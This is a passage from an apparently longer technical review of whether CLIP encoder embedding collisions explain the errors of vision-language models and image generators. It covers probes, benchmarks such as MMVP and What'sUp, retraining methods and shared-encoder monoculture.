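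The left/right pairs in set A are much closer together than MMVP's cut-off of 0.95 requires, yet LLaVA-1.5 answers nearly all of them correctly. It does worst on the second row, where the embeddings are farther apart. A high pooled similarity is therefore not enough to make a vision-language model fail. In the last row, two models that receive the image through the same frozen encoder score 97.1% and 13.7%, so CLIP's image encoder had not removed the distinction, whatever caused Phi-3-V's errors.

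The scores show the models' best performance rather than their usual performance. Li and colleagues tried several wordings and chose those that worked well, because LLaVA-1.5 was sensitive to small changes in wording. For instance, accuracy was low when the question ended with "Answer on or under". LLaVA also did worse with more options. When it had to choose among left, right, on and under, it was right on 62.1% of single images but got all four photographs in a set right only 14.6% of the time, while CLIP never got all four right.

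LLaVA's advantage extends beyond staged photographs to images from COCO. In 2,687 test cases, a model chooses between two captions that differ only in a word for position. LLaVA-1.5 was right 96.0% of the time for captions that place one object in the picture and 82.3% for captions that relate two objects. CLIP scored 48.9% and 51.1%, about the same as guessing (50%). Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data, or giving it a stronger text encoder, left it near chance.

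The cosines in the table describe CLIP's pooled embeddings, but LLaVA-1.5 reads 576 patch vectors. When a retrained LLaVA received only the class token, pair accuracy fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. The retraining updated only a small number of weights, which probably explains why even the ordinary version did worse than the LLaVA-1.5 in the table. The pooled collision predicted failure for the class-token system but not for the ordinary LLaVA.

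A single vector can preserve the distinction if the model is given the question when it encodes the image. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to turn an image into a single embedding, which they compared with caption embeddings by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. When the prompt contained the question, for example whether the dog was to the left or right of the table, pair accuracy on What'sUp was 95.1%. When the prompt only instructed the model to represent the image, it was 0.0%. On MMVP, the scores were 30.0% with the question and 9.3% without it. If training prompts rarely omitted the question, the unfamiliar prompt may account for some of the drop. But the 95.1% is hard to reconcile with the idea that cosine similarity or a single vector is the obstacle. CLIP encodes an image without any information about which details will matter, and its embedding seldom captures left and right.

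### Reading orientation from patch vectors

A linear probe tests more directly whether an embedding contains a fact. If the probe succeeds, the fact is present in some readable form, but a failure may mean that the fact is absent, that the probe is too simple, or that it was trained on too few examples.

In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) trained probes on the image encoders of four vision-language models to predict the angle of a rotated image or object. The models were LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 (both CLIP), LLaVA-OneVision (SigLIP) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (its own vision transformer). For the CLIP models, they pasted a round cut-out of a dog, a train or a lizard onto a background and rotated it in one-degree steps. For the other two, they rotated whole photographs or objects within them.

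For each scene, the researchers joined all the patch vectors into one list, which has 589,824 numbers for LLaVA-1.5. One probe predicted the sine of the angle and another predicted the cosine. The average error was under 3 degrees in every scene and ranged from 0.67 to 2.08 degrees for LLaVA-1.5's encoder.

The models themselves estimated rotation very poorly. When asked for the angle between the original dog photograph and each of 180 rotated copies, LLaVA-OneVision answered 90 degrees 149 times and 180 degrees 28 times, and Qwen2.5-VL answered 90 degrees 142 times. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that the encoders preserve orientation and that the fault must lie elsewhere.

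The probes support only a narrow version of that claim. Each probe was trained and tested on rotations of the same scene, with a random 80% of the angles used for training. A test image at 47 degrees therefore almost always had a near-copy at 46 or 48 degrees in the training set. Copying the angle of the closest training image could give an average error of about one degree, even without a general representation of orientation. A probe on the raw pixels might also do well, but the researchers don't report results for one.

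A supplementary test supports the same conclusion. Rotating the background as well as the object made the estimates of the object's angle nearly random. So the probes had learned how the patch vectors change as one object turns in one fixed scene. A vision-language model has to recognise the angles of new objects in new settings, which requires a more general encoding of angle. Training a probe on many scenes and testing it on others would show whether the encoders provide one.

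Gopinath and colleagues also measured how widely the encoders spread the information. They replaced numbers in one image's vectors with those from an image rotated by 9 degrees, until the probe predicted 9 degrees for the first image. With LLaVA-OneVision this took at least 540,000 replacements out of about 3.4 million numbers, and with Qwen2.5-VL at least 128,000. They suggest that such scattered information may be hard for language models to use. The probe may have exaggerated the scatter, though, because it was fitted with ridge regression, which favours many small weights over a few large ones.

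The study establishes that rotated versions of a scene are not exact collisions in the patch vectors. It doesn't compare pooled embeddings, so it can't show whether a collision search would have selected these images.

### Details that models receive but misreport

LLaVA-1.5 does well on What'sUp but gets only about 25% of MMVP's pairs right, even though many What'sUp pairs have more similar embeddings. To see whether LLaVA receives the relevant details in MMVP, Li and colleagues relaxed the scoring. Suppose one image shows a butterfly with open wings and the other shows one with closed wings, and LLaVA answers "open" for both, but with more confidence for the first. The usual scoring counts this pair as wrong, but the relaxed scoring counts it as right because LLaVA's confidence differs between the images in the correct direction.

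Guessing gives 50% on this measure. LLaVA-1.5 scored 73.3% and CLIP 64.0%, compared with 25.3% and 14.0% under the usual scoring. If a model either reads a pair correctly or guesses at random, these scores imply that LLaVA reads 47% of the pairs correctly and CLIP 28%. So on many of the pairs LLaVA fails under the usual scoring, the image does affect how strongly it prefers an answer, but not enough to change which answer it gives. On the remaining pairs, the test can't show whether the embedding lacks the information or the model fails to read it.

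The researchers also tried a decoding method called M3ID, which strengthens the image's influence while the model writes its answer. At step $t$, it takes the log-probability of each possible next token with the image, $l_c$, and without it, $l_u$. Unless the model is already confident, M3ID scores the token by

$$l_c + (e^{\lambda t}-1)(l_c-l_u)$$

The second term favours tokens that the image makes more likely, and its weight grows as the answer gets longer. With $\lambda = 0.15$, the weight is 0.16 at the first token and 3.5 at the tenth. LLaVA-1.5's pair accuracy rose from 25.3% to 31.3%, or nine more pairs out of 150. The increase is consistent with the relaxed scoring, but it is too small to be strong evidence by itself.

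A model may also describe a detail correctly and then get it wrong in a yes-or-no question. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) calls this laziness and introduces LazyBench to measure it. The benchmark's 101 images come from pairs with CLIP similarities between 0.96 and 0.99, and were kept because GPT-4V tended to get questions about the pairs' visible differences wrong. In one example, the model is asked whether a motorcycle racer is wearing a long-sleeved suit, when the suit is sleeveless, and is separately asked to describe what he is wearing on his upper body.

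GPT-4o answered 60.4% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but gave the right detail in 84.2% of the descriptions. LLaVA-1.6, which here combined CLIP's image encoder with a 13-billion-parameter language model, scored 35.6% and 70.3%. For 48 of the 65 yes-or-no questions it got wrong, its description was correct. So for most of its wrong answers, the relevant detail had reached the language model, even though the images came from a search for CLIP collisions.

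The gap between the yes-or-no questions and the requests for a description is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues selected the questions based on GPT-4V's mistakes, which lowers the yes-or-no scores of GPT-4V and probably of similar models. The right answer is also always "no", and each question contains a plausible false detail, while the request for a description contains none. When the researchers asked about things unrelated to the image as a check, GPT-4o correctly said no to 96.0% of the questions, so it doesn't say yes to everything, but it may still be inclined to accept a plausible suggestion.

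Zhao and colleagues stress that 75% of GPT-4o's yes-or-no errors came with a correct description of the image. But GPT-4o described 84% of all the images correctly, so if errors on the two tasks were unrelated, about 84% of its yes-or-no errors would come with a correct description. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that easy questions cause a distinct kind of error.

A second test avoids the selection problem by using VQA-v2, a widely used dataset that didn't come from a collision search. Zhao and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-13B 1,000 yes-or-no questions from it. The model answered 192 incorrectly, but in 79 of those cases (41%) a GPT-4 model judged its description of the image correct. On LazyBench, asking for the description first raised yes-or-no accuracy from 28.7% to 52.5% for GPT-4V and from 60.4% to 71.3% for GPT-4o. Neither the encoder nor the image changed, so the improvement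 must come from better use of the information the models had already received.

### Rebuilding captions from their embeddings

The results for text point more to the encoder. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested how much of a caption survives in its pooled embedding. They trained the language model T5-large on about three million web captions to reconstruct each caption from its embedding alone. They then tested it on 18,100 new captions, many of them deliberately odd, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so that T5 couldn't fill gaps by guessing likely words.

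A reconstruction counted only if it matched the caption word for word. For captions without numbers or negation, T5 recovered 28.5% from the text encoder of CLIP's ViT-L/14 model and 13.2% from that of the smaller ViT-B/32 model. It recovered 41.6% from SBERT, an encoder trained on text without images. The table shows the results for several kinds of caption, including those for RoBERTa-CLIP, a CLIP-style model whose text encoder was first trained on ordinary text.

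| Kind of caption | CLIP ViT-L/14 | RoBERTa-CLIP | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 81.8% | 17.0% | 91.8% |
| "a cat and a dog" | 48.4% | 47.6% | 56.0% |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 37.2% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 23.6% | 24.0% | 32.8% |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 17.8% | 34.0% | 44.8% |
| "two cats yawning" | 16.8% | 6.4% | 33.2% |
| "a cat that is not yawning" | 7.8% | 58.4% | 19.4% |
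| "two cats and four dogs" | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Many of the weakest rows match MultiMon's categories, including negation, numbers and spatial relations. RoBERTa-CLIP does far better on negation than CLIP, probably because negation is much more common in ordinary text than in captions. This may also help explain why MultiMon found so many negation pairs, since its reference model, DistilRoBERTa, is a smaller relative of RoBERTa and may preserve negation better than CLIP.

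A single vector can hold enough information to reproduce these captions. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned another T5 encoder to compress each caption into 1,024 numbers, and T5 rebuilt 92.9% of the captions exactly from those numbers. The larger CLIP text embedding has 768 numbers, which is only modestly fewer. The information CLIP keeps depends mainly on its training, which rewards matching captions to images rather than reproducing their wording.

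A failed reconstruction is weaker evidence of information loss than an exact collision. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right, so "three of shrimp" was marked wrong for "three shrimps", although the number had survived. T5 also tended to add details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". A downstream system needs to recover only one word to distinguish "a cat to the left of a dog" from "a cat to the right of a dog". Kamath and colleagues could have measured this by comparing the probabilities T5 assigned to the two captions given the embedding. The low scores make information loss plausible, especially for counts of two kinds of animal at once, but they don't prove it.

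To test whether the details lost from text embeddings affect image matching, the researchers collected 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word, such as a person before and after opening an umbrella. Models did poorly on photographs that depended on a kind of detail T5 couldn't recover from their text embeddings, and some also did poorly on details T5 could recover. The researchers conclude that recoverability is "necessary (but not sufficient)" for a CLIP-style model to match captions to images.

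For attributes, the encoder may keep the distinction while the downstream system fails to read it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025), cited by Li and colleagues, reports that linear probes can recover which attribute belongs to which object from image embeddings alone and from text embeddings alone. CLIP loses the pairing when it compares an image with a text by cosine similarity. It then acts like a bag-of-words model, which registers which words occur but not how they fit together, so it treats "an orange cat and a brown dog" like "a brown cat and an orange dog".

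This is consistent with the 23.6% in the table, since choosing between a few combinations is much easier than reproducing a sentence. It is evidence against the idea that CLIP only adds up objects and attributes without encoding which belong together. Attribute errors in cosine matching therefore don't imply that the two images or the two captions collide. The embeddings may differ clearly, but along directions that the two encoders don't share.

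### Which collisions predict which errors

How well a collision predicts an error depends on whether the system reads the vector that collides and on how it reads it.

| Collision | Downstream system | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical data before or after encoding | Any system that receives only those data | Chance accuracy at best, whatever the system does with the data |
| Near match in pooled embeddings | Retrieval or classification by cosine similarity | Usually the same answer for both inputs |
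| Near match in pooled image embeddings | A vision-language model that reads only the pooled vector | Usually the same answer for both images |
| Near match in pooled image embeddings | A vision-language model that reads patch vectors | Uncertain, and nearly always correct in some cases |
| Near match in pooled text embeddings | An image generator that relies on the end marker | Errors likely for details such as numbers and negation |

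The claim in the first row is proven. The second and third claims rest largely on tests of spatial relations, where CLIP and the class-token LLaVA both scored far below chance on pairs. The last claim is inferred from Kamath and colleagues' reconstructions and the padding in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

The fourth row covers most open vision-language models. For these models, a pooled collision is only a reason to test a question. They found MMVP's questions hard, and their scores correlated with CLIP's across visual patterns, but What'sUp shows that questions about equally close images can be easy. For better predictions, a tester should search the model's patch vectors instead. Averaging these vectors would hide small details, so the search should compare images patch by patch and look for pairs that nearly match even in the region that contains the answer. It should also measure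 the remaining difference relative to the ordinary variation between photographs that share an answer, because that ratio determines how often a linear reader errs.

When a model has failed on a pair, a few checks can narrow down the cause. If the processed images are identical, only new image data can help. If the model describes the detail correctly when asked, or favors the correct answer under relaxed scoring, the detail reached it and the encoder isn't the main problem. If it does neither, a probe trained on other scenes can test whether the patch vectors contain the detail. A failed probe is inconclusive, and the most direct test is then to replace or retrain the encoder and see whether the model's answers improve.

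## What happens downstream when the encoder is replaced or retrained

If collisions cause a system's errors, an encoder that separates the colliding inputs should remove those errors. Researchers have tried adding a second encoder, retraining CLIP and building new systems on other encoders. Vision-language models built on better encoders usually improve, but they still fail on most of the pairs that collide in CLIP. The improvement seems to depend on retraining the rest of the system, so a better encoder alone does little for existing products.

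### Adding a second image encoder

*Eyes Wide Shut?* tested whether LLaVA does better on CLIP-blind pairs when it also receives features from DINOv2, the encoder that tells those pairs apart. The paper calls this Mixture-of-Features. In the additive version, LLaVA receives a weighted sum of the two encoders' patch vectors,

$$z = (1-r)\,z_{\text{CLIP}} + r\,z_{\text{DINOv2}}$$

and the researchers trained a separate LLaVA for each of seven values of $r$. The last column of the table gives scores on the LLaVA benchmark, which they used to measure how well a model follows instructions.

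| DINOv2 share $r$ | MMVP pair accuracy | LLaVA benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 0.625 | 15.0% | 76.4 |
| 0.75 | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 0.875 | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 1 | 13.4% | 68.5 |

A simple collision account doesn't easily explain the last row. DINOv2 embeds the two images of every MMVP pair far apart, yet LLaVA got only 13.4% of the pairs right with DINOv2 as its only vision encoder, so separating the inputs was not enough. DINOv2 learned without captions, which may have made its features hard for the language model to connect with words.

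All seven scores are also below the 25% expected from guessing, so a change that only made LLaVA's answers more random would raise its pair accuracy too. Item accuracy would help distinguish more random answers from better vision.

The interleaved version gives each encoder its own connector. The language model then receives CLIP's vector for a patch, followed by DINOv2's vector for the same patch, and so on through the image. This doubles the number of image tokens but leaves CLIP's features intact. At a resolution of 224 pixels, LLaVA's pair accuracy rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and its LLaVA benchmark score rose slightly, from 81.8 to 82.8. (The paper's reported gain of 10.7 points uses a higher-resolution LLaVA, which scored 6.0%, as the baseline.)

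LLaVA-1.5 is a better test because it is much better at two-option questions. With interleaved features at its usual 336 pixels, its score rose from 24.7% to 31.3%, or from 37 correct pairs to 47. But its LLaVA benchmark score fell from 84.7 to 81.8, and its score on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, fell from 61.3 to 58.7.

DINOv2 has an advantage on MMVP because the search kept only pairs that DINOv2 distinguishes. MAE, another encoder trained on images alone, had no such advantage. At 224 pixels, LLaVA-1.5 still scored 27.3% with MAE and 28.0% with DINOv2, a difference of one pair, so the way pairs were selected is probably not the main reason for the gain.

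The gain still doesn't show that the encoder caused the original errors. Li and colleagues point out that the decoding method M3ID improves LLaVA-1.5 by about the same amount with CLIP as the only image encoder.

### Finetuning with hard negative captions

Captions that differ only in a word such as "left" rarely appear in the same batch, so an obvious remedy is to add hard negative captions, which are wrong captions that closely resemble the right one.

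Li and colleagues finetuned three CLIP-style encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP) on LLaVA-1.5's training data, converted into captions. In a second version, they added hard negatives by swapping phrases, for example replacing "on the left" with "on the right". The table gives pair accuracy on the left/right photographs of What'sUp, with set A before the slash and set B after it.

| Encoder | Original | Finetuned | Finetuned with hard negatives |
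|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9% / 10.8% | 1.9% / 5.9% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| SigLIP | 1.9% / 5.9% | 1.0% / 3.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 1.0% / 4.9% | 4.9% / 2.0% | 1.9% / 2.0% |

The finetuned encoders were right on 48.0% to 53.9% of single images, where guessing gives 50%. SigLIP with hard negatives got exactly half of the images right but no complete pairs, so it must have chosen the same caption for both images in every pair.

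In most of these runs, the researchers froze the image encoder and trained only the text side. Their failure fits the collision account well, because changing the captions' embeddings can't easily separate two images whose own embeddings almost coincide. But finetuning SigLIP's image encoder too didn't help, possibly because the hard negatives were captions and not images. The loss doesn't directly push apart two nearly identical photographs with their objects exchanged unless both are in the batch. Li and colleagues caution that they neither trained from scratch nor used very large batches.

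A version of CLIP that combined its patch vectors with information about their positions scored 22.3% on set A, up from 1.9% but still no better than guessing. Also replacing the text encoder with one made from Llama 3 lowered the score to 10.7%.

Training on hard negatives can help an encoder recognize the kind of change they contain. Kang and colleagues compared CLIP's ViT-B/32 model with NegCLIP, which was trained on captions with altered word order. NegCLIP scored 72.4% on attributes in Visual Genome photographs, compared with 61.3% for CLIP. Its gain on What'sUp was smaller (33.2% compared with 31.9%), and it did worse than CLIP on a test of negation (31.4% compared with 39.2%).

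*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) retrained CLIP on long captions and on instruction-based image editing data, which pairs each picture with an edited version. These pairs provide near-identical images, which caption swaps do not. The paper reports a substantial improvement on MMVP-VLM.

### Comparing words with patches

Kang and colleagues conclude from their geometric proof that retraining can't fix a space with one vector per image, so they leave both encoders unchanged and replace the cosine score. They compute the cosine similarity between every word vector in the caption and every patch vector in the image, and a small convolutional network converts the resulting word-by-patch grid into a single score.

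Words such as "left of" have no visible counterpart, and CLIP's vectors for them were of little use. The researchers therefore overwrote those rows with fixed random numbers, a different set for each word, so the network could learn what each set means. They trained it on about 20,000 examples, each with a matching pair and a hard negative pair. One network learned from rendered 3D scenes and another from COCO photographs.

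| Test | Guessing | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Trained on 3D scenes | Trained on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind (attributes) | 25% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| Visual Genome (attributes) | 50% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 68.1% |
| What'sUp (positions) | 25% | 30.5% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| COCO (positions) | 50% | 48.9% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| NegBench on COCO (negation) | 25% | 41.5% | 38.8% | 48.6% |

The pooled embeddings collide exactly as before, so the gain on positions must come from information in the patch vectors. This agrees with LLaVA's success on the same photographs. The negation results are weaker, and the network trained on 3D scenes did worse than plain CLIP.

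The network also depends on a list of words to overwrite. When a language model extended the list automatically, accuracy on positions in VL-Checklist, a test with less predictable wording, rose from 50.8% for CLIP to 63.5%. On SugarCrepe captions with two nouns swapped, it rose only from 60.2% to 63.8%. The remedy makes search slower, because a system has to compute a grid for every image-caption pair. It also doesn't help image generators or vision-language models, which don't use CLIP's score.

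### Retraining CLIP with an image generator

Another group of methods retrains the image encoder with feedback from an image generator. *Diffusion Feedback Helps CLIP See Better* (2024) introduced the approach under the name DIVA. The method adds noise to a photograph and gives the noisy version to a frozen generator, together with CLIP's features of the original. The generator predicts the noise, and the prediction error trains the encoder. With $x_t$ for the photograph $x$ at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ for the noise, $G$ for the generator and $E$ for the encoder, the loss is

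$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_G(x_t, t, E(x)) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

This loss penalises collisions directly. If two photographs have the same embedding, the generator receives the same input for both and will reconstruct at least one of them less well. The encoder can lower the loss by separating them, even if no caption mentions the difference. *un²CLIP* derives the loss as a way to maximise the information that the embedding contains about the image. It uses a frozen generator that was trained to turn CLIP embeddings back into images. Freezing it encourages the new embeddings to stay close to the old ones, so that CLIP's text encoder still matches them.

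*Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a contrastive element. Its method, DCR, trains the encoder so that an image and an altered copy of it lead to similar noise predictions, while other images lead to different ones. The paper applies DCR to six encoders: two versions each of OpenAI's CLIP, MetaCLIP (Meta's reproduction of CLIP) and SigLIP. The averages below, calculated from the paper's results, show pair accuracy on MMVP-VLM.

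| Pattern | Original encoders | After DCR |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 17.8% |
| Presence of specific features | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| State and condition | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Quantity and count | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Position and relations | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| Colour and appearance | 51.1% | 75.6% |
| Structure | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Text | 13.3% | 24.4% |
| Viewpoint | 33.3% | 43.3% |
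| Average | 27.2% | 36.7% |

Performance on colour improved most. Performance on orientation and position stayed below chance, so these encoders still tend to treat pairs that differ in those ways alike. On the 224-pixel version of OpenAI's CLIP, none of the four generator-based methods that Han and colleagues compared improved performance on orientation.

To see whether the gains carry over, Han and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 on encoders from all four methods, keeping the rest of the training unchanged. The NaturalBench scores are for whole groups of questions, and CV-Bench tests spatial relations and counting. The second column gives the encoder's own MMVP-VLM score at 336 pixels, LLaVA-1.5's usual input resolution.

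| Image encoder | Encoder alone, MMVP-VLM | LLaVA-1.5, MMVP | LLaVA-1.5, NaturalBench | LLaVA-1.5, CV-Bench on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 20.0% | 24.7% | 17.6% | 60.9% |
| DIVA | 25.2% | 31.3% | 22.3% | 63.4% |
| GenHancer | 29.6% | 30.7% | 24.4% | 63.6% |
| un²CLIP | 30.4% | 31.3% | – | 65.1% |
| DCR | 31.1% | 31.3% | 25.3% | 65.5% |

These results are the best evidence that the encoder contributes to the errors, because Han and colleagues changed only the encoder. On NaturalBench and CV-Bench, better encoders also led to better vision-language models, in the same order. This pattern didn't hold on MMVP, where LLaVA-1.5 scored the same with DIVA's encoder as with DCR's, although DIVA's had improved only half as much.

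The MMVP figures are too coarse to support a stronger conclusion. The scores of 30.7% and 31.3% differ by one pair, and the gain over the original is nine or ten pairs out of 150. The four results also aren't independent, since they share a baseline and a set of questions. They are consistent with the result for interleaved DINOv2 features, but in each case LLaVA-1.5 still failed more than 100 of the 150 pairs.

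DCR and GenHancer also train the encoder through its class token, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives patch vectors. This training changes the patch vectors only because the same network produces them and the class token. A method that trained the patch vectors directly might help LLaVA more.

### Replacing the encoder in a finished system

In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study how to upgrade a vision-language model's encoder without retraining anything else. Their method, ComCLIP, freezes CLIP's text encoder and retrains the image encoder with three losses. The first is CLIP's contrastive loss, the second penalises distance from the old embeddings, and the third encourages images to have the same nearest neighbours as in DINOv2.

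Wang and colleagues attribute most of the damage that further contrastive training does to CLIP to the temperature $\tau$, whereas earlier work attributed it to small batches. For a given image, training pushes one wrong caption away $e^{\Delta/\tau}$ times as hard as another, where $\Delta$ is the first caption's cosine with the image minus the second's. Suppose a near-copy of the correct caption has a cosine 0.14 higher than that of an unrelated caption. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the near-copy is pushed only about 7 times as hard, so training keeps disturbing captions that CLIP already handles well. At 0.01, the ratio is about 1.2 million. In their experiments with ViT-B/16, average zero-shot accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.9% at the higher temperature and rose to 62.9% at the lower one.

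ComCLIP raised the MMVP-VLM score of CLIP's ViT-L/14 from 17.8% to 24.2%, averaged over three training runs. Averaging matters because scores vary between runs. Three runs on the smaller ViT-B/16 got 16, 20 and 24 of the 135 pairs right, and many published differences on this benchmark are no larger than that eight-pair gap.

When Wang and colleagues put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and kept everything else frozen, the average of nine scores changed by 0.02%. Four scores rose, three fell and two stayed the same. Two other retrained versions of CLIP each lowered six of the nine. MMVP wasn't among the tests, so an improvement on colliding pairs could have gone unnoticed. The researchers used 224-pixel encoders in every test, including the baseline, although LLaVA-1.5 was trained with a 336-pixel one.

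Still, one would expect this result from how the parts connect. If retraining changes a patch vector by $\Delta z$, the output of a linear connector $W$ changes by $W\Delta z$. The connector and the language model learned from the old vectors, so they may suppress this change or fail to use it.

*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows that the benefit of replacing an encoder can depend on how the connector is trained. The researchers replaced CLIP's ViT-L/14 with the larger DFN ViT-H/14 in several vision-language models. When they trained the connector before finetuning the whole model, scores rose by 4.5 points on recognising fine-grained categories and by 1.2 on general question answering. Without this step, fine-grained scores rose by only 2.8 points and general question answering fell by 2.5.

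Developers who are building a new system anyway clearly benefit from newer encoders. *SigLIP 2* (2025) trained the language model Gemma 2 with several frozen encoders and found that SigLIP 2 beat SigLIP at every size and resolution. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine best combinations of encoder and language model all use SigLIP 2. *SigLIP-HD by Fine-to-Coarse Supervision* (2026) retrained SigLIP 2 to capture finer detail, and the score of a vision-language model built on it rose from 43.5 to 48.3 on HRBench, a test of fine-grained perception. These tests cover general abilities, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating images whose embeddings used to collide.

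### Replacing the text encoder of an image generator

*DiT-Air* (2025) compared several text encoders within one generator design to isolate the encoder's effect. A CLIP-style encoder did best on most benchmarks. Language models came close and did especially well on GenEval, while T5-XXL generally trailed. These results suggest that contrastively trained text encoders can be suitable for image generation and that T5 is not automatically better.

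Unlike ordinary CLIP, the best-performing encoder was bidirectional, so each word's vector can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. In "a bowl with few apples", the vector for "bowl" can then include the quantity. The bidirectional version consistently outperformed the ordinary one, so the encoder's structure matters as well as its training loss. The final DiT-Air model combines the bidirectional encoder with a language model.

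How the generator uses the encoder matters too. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compared CLIP, T5-XXL and several language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The language models were larger and newer than T5 but did worse when the generator received only their last layer, so better language understanding doesn't by itself produce better images.

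### One encoder in many products

If many products rely on the same encoder, they may all fail on the same inputs. Writers on technology policy call this dependence algorithmic monoculture. Suppose three products are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of questions, and a user can catch most mistakes by asking a second product. If a shared encoder causes all the errors, all three are wrong on the same 20% of questions, and asking a second product doesn't help.

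Most of the models evaluated in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, including the LLaVA series and Molmo, use the same 336-pixel version of CLIP. Each model has its own copy of the encoder and a connector trained on it, so publishing a better encoder doesn't change existing models. The ComCLIP experiment suggests that swapping in the better encoder without further training may not help much either.

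But a shared encoder doesn't determine all of a model's errors. Li and colleagues tested three models built on CLIP's frozen image encoder on a caption-matching version of MMVP. Phi-3-V got 30.7% of the pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0% and LLaMA-3-V got 50.0%. Much of the difference between right and wrong answers must come from the connector, the language model or their training.

Different encoders can also lead to the same errors. Prompts that failed on CLIP-based generators often failed on DeepFloyd too, although it uses T5, and encoders from OpenAI, Meta and Google all score near or below chance on orientation in MMVP-VLM. The shared errors may come from the habits of people who write captions, which all these encoders learn from, rather than from any particular set of weights. If so, a product that replaces CLIP with SigLIP is less independent of its competitors than it appears.

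Image generators now use a wider range of text encoders. *TextTIGER* (2025) uses five generators to cover this range, and only one of them, Dreamlike 2.0, relies on CLIP alone.

A direct test of the argument would compare the models' errors question by question. If two models are each wrong on 40% of questions and their errors are independent, they would both be wrong on 16%. Difficult questions raise that figure for any two models, so the test should compare pairs that share an encoder with equally accurate pairs that don't. Any additional overlap in errors among the pairs that share an encoder would measure how much the shared encoder matters.
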